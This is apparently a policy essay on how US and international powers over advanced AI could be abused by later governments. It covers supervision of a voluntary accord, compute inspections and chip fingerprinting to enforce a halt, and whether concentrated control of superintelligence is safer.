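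Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* (2026), its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, who wrote the memo justifying the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. Nothing published by then gave the group a role in enforcing the accord. In November the Justice Department created a task force to work with Clayton against fraud and foreign interference in AI (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)).

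The administration's AI officials nevertheless began to supervise the accord. On 3 December they met the companies and announced deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire auditors and form internal monitoring teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by the end of January.

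The accord would give a successor no new legal powers, but a successor could still use it to pressure companies, because the signatories depend on the government for contracts and permits. If an official privately told a signatory that it had fallen short, the company would have no statutory definition to cite and perhaps no formal order to challenge. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A compulsory audit law with clear terms may leave a hostile official less room to pressure companies than a voluntary pledge does.

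### What a halt would have to watch

The case for stopping a technology altogether is strongest if it would let almost anyone destroy civilisation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed, but there may be a black one that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. Nuclear bombs require rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery.

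If one person in a million would use such a bomb, a world of eight billion people would have 8,000 bombers, and police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight. Bostrom therefore thinks that a world with such a technology could survive only with extremely effective preventive policing. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones, while AI watches the recordings and alerts officers. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world at $140 per person a year would cost less than 1 per cent of world income. He does not recommend building this system and acknowledges that it could help a despot.

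In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and then last for a thousand more. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if only one is left. Totalitarian regimes have so far lost wars, or softened when a leader died and his successors lost their zeal. Their subjects could also see from foreign countries that people could live better. Caplan worried that longer lives and better surveillance could remove the problem of succession, and that a world government would leave no foreign countries for comparison.

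These are guesses, as Caplan admitted, but they allow a rough comparison of the risks. If lasting totalitarianism is as bad as the end of civilisation, creating a world government to stop a dangerous technology is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of destruction by at least 20 percentage points. The reduction would have to be nearly 25 points if the alternative is a world that keeps its many countries.

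Countries could halt advanced AI without a world government, at least at first. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Only a few companies can make the chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Countries could register the chips and inspect one another's data centres. From 1988 to 2001, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors lived outside each other's missile factories and checked what came out of the gates.

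Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would collect these fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show a training record that could have produced them. An undeclared training run would leave fingerprints that matched no record.

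The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, set out much stricter limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so at 40 per cent efficiency, 16 of them would need about

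10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 160 million seconds, or five years,

to reach the limit. Anyone training a forbidden model in a reasonable time would need a cluster that inspectors could look for.

The Institute also wants to restrict research into more efficient training, because better methods would let smaller clusters do the same work. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and the number falls by two-thirds each year. After five years it would take about 400 chips, and after ten years two. Governments enforcing a halt would then have to choose between policing what researchers study and searching offices and homes. A halt enforced only at data centres will eventually fail, though probably later than these figures suggest, since researchers need large computers to test new methods and a halt would take those away.

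The power to inspect large data centres seems fairly safe to pass on to a later government, even a bad one. It covers a limited number of companies and sites, and a bad government could easily create it by asking chip makers for their sales records, so refusing to create it now would achieve little. The main danger is an exemption for the government's own laboratories, because a halt that binds everyone else gives the state a monopoly. With foreign inspectors and no exemptions, a halt would limit what a bad successor could inherit, which building and licensing don't do. The power to monitor researchers and search homes for chips would be much more dangerous to pass on, and much harder for a bad government to create quickly.

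If no government can stop development, nobody can stop a project that its own developers know to be dangerous. This matters less the more people can limit the damage in other ways. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic measures based on the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse, and that governments should concentrate on resilience. Resilience might mean repairing software quickly or being able to make vaccines at short notice, neither of which gives officials much power over anyone. Resilience would not be enough if AI turned out to be one of Bostrom's black balls.

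### One controller or many

Under a weak government, either companies or anyone with a copy would decide what advanced AI does. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a 2026 essay, concludes that the fewer people who first control superintelligence, the better. Its two arguments concern the ruler's character and what would happen if everyone had such a system.

The argument about character starts from the claim that most people, including most powerful people, wish others more good than ill. On this view, rulers have been cruel mainly because they were afraid, wanted other people's wealth or got bad advice. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and more wealth than he could use, and he could get the truth by asking. The essay predicts that such a ruler would become a better person over decades or centuries, and it puts the chance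 of a good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent.

History fits parts of this argument. Leopold II of Belgium had his agents brutalise the people of the Congo for rubber, which a superintelligence could presumably make without them. But some of the worst crimes brought no material gain. Nazi Germany murdered millions of people while its war economy was desperately short of workers. Good information doesn't always help either. In July 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned Mao Zedong about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed him and pressed on, and the famine got much worse. According to the essay, a ruler could order his AI to flatter him, but few probably would.

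A commenter objects that a ruler who hurts people for a small profit shows how little he cares about them. The essay's reply is that a little care is enough when the ruler gives up nothing by being generous. That may be true of food and medicine, but it doesn't work when a ruler wants obedience or worship, because he can't get these while letting people refuse them. The experiments with appointed leaders also count against the idea that security improves people.

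The argument against giving everyone superintelligence is stronger. If each copy can invent weapons or build a better AI, the most vicious owner may be able to destroy everyone else before they can defend themselves. Preventing that would require monitoring every workshop and computer, and whoever did this would hold the concentrated power that wide access was meant to avoid.

This counts against letting everyone have superintelligence, but it doesn't show that one person should have it. The essay puts the chance that the people likeliest to gain control would be truly horrible at 1 to 10 per cent. Take 5 per cent, and assume that each person's character is independent of the others':

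| Who controls the superintelligence | Chance that horrible people can use it as they like |
|---|---|
| One person | 5% |
| Five people, at least three of whom have to agree | 0.1% |
| Five people with separate systems, any of which could cause a disaster | 23% |
| A hundred people with separate systems | 99% |

Five people are much safer than one if they all have to agree, but much more dangerous if each can act alone. In practice, people who share control may have chosen one another because they think alike, so the 0.1 per cent figure is too optimistic. Someone also has to keep three of them from shutting out the other two. Still, the essay accepts that a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one ruler, and that it would be much better if some democratic process directed the group. It also says that a slowdown or pause would be better than any of these.

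Concentrating power also removes the chance to correct a mistake. If a secure ruler with a superintelligence turned out to be cruel, the chance of ousting him in any given year would be close to zero.

### Powers that are safer to pass on

Powers are safer when they are narrow and leave officials little discretion, when outsiders can see officials using them, and when a later government or court can reverse what officials did with them.

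| Power | Scope | Officials' discretion | Can outsiders see it in use? | Can others reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the leading AI project | Anything the AI can do | Very large | Mostly not | Perhaps not, once it is far ahead |
| Licensing models by a vague standard | Every model that needs a licence | Large | Refusals yes, private threats no | Yes, though a company may fail first |
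| Requiring plans and random audits | Records and tests | Small | Yes | Easily |
| Supervising a voluntary accord | Whatever the companies accept | Undefined | Only partly | Easily, unless companies have already given in |
| Inspecting large data centres | Large clusters of chips | Small, if the threshold is a number | Yes, if inspectors include foreigners | Fairly easily |
| Monitoring individuals to enforce a halt | Everyone | Very large | Mostly not | Hardly, since copies of the records survive |

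Rules that leave officials little discretion can miss dangers that lawmakers didn't foresee. An auditor might discover that a model does something alarming that no law mentions. A limited emergency power could, for example, let officials stop the model's release for two weeks if they published their reasons, after which they would need a judge's approval to continue. A malicious government could still use this power to disrupt a company, but it could not quietly keep the company under threat for years.

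Making rules easy to reverse can also help a bad government, which will want to repeal whatever restrains it. Legislators should therefore have government powers, such as the power to stop a model, expire on a fixed date unless renewed, but keep limits on government, such as a ban on using AI to watch citizens, in force unless repealed. When a power expires, the activity it authorized must also stop, which did not happen under Section 702.
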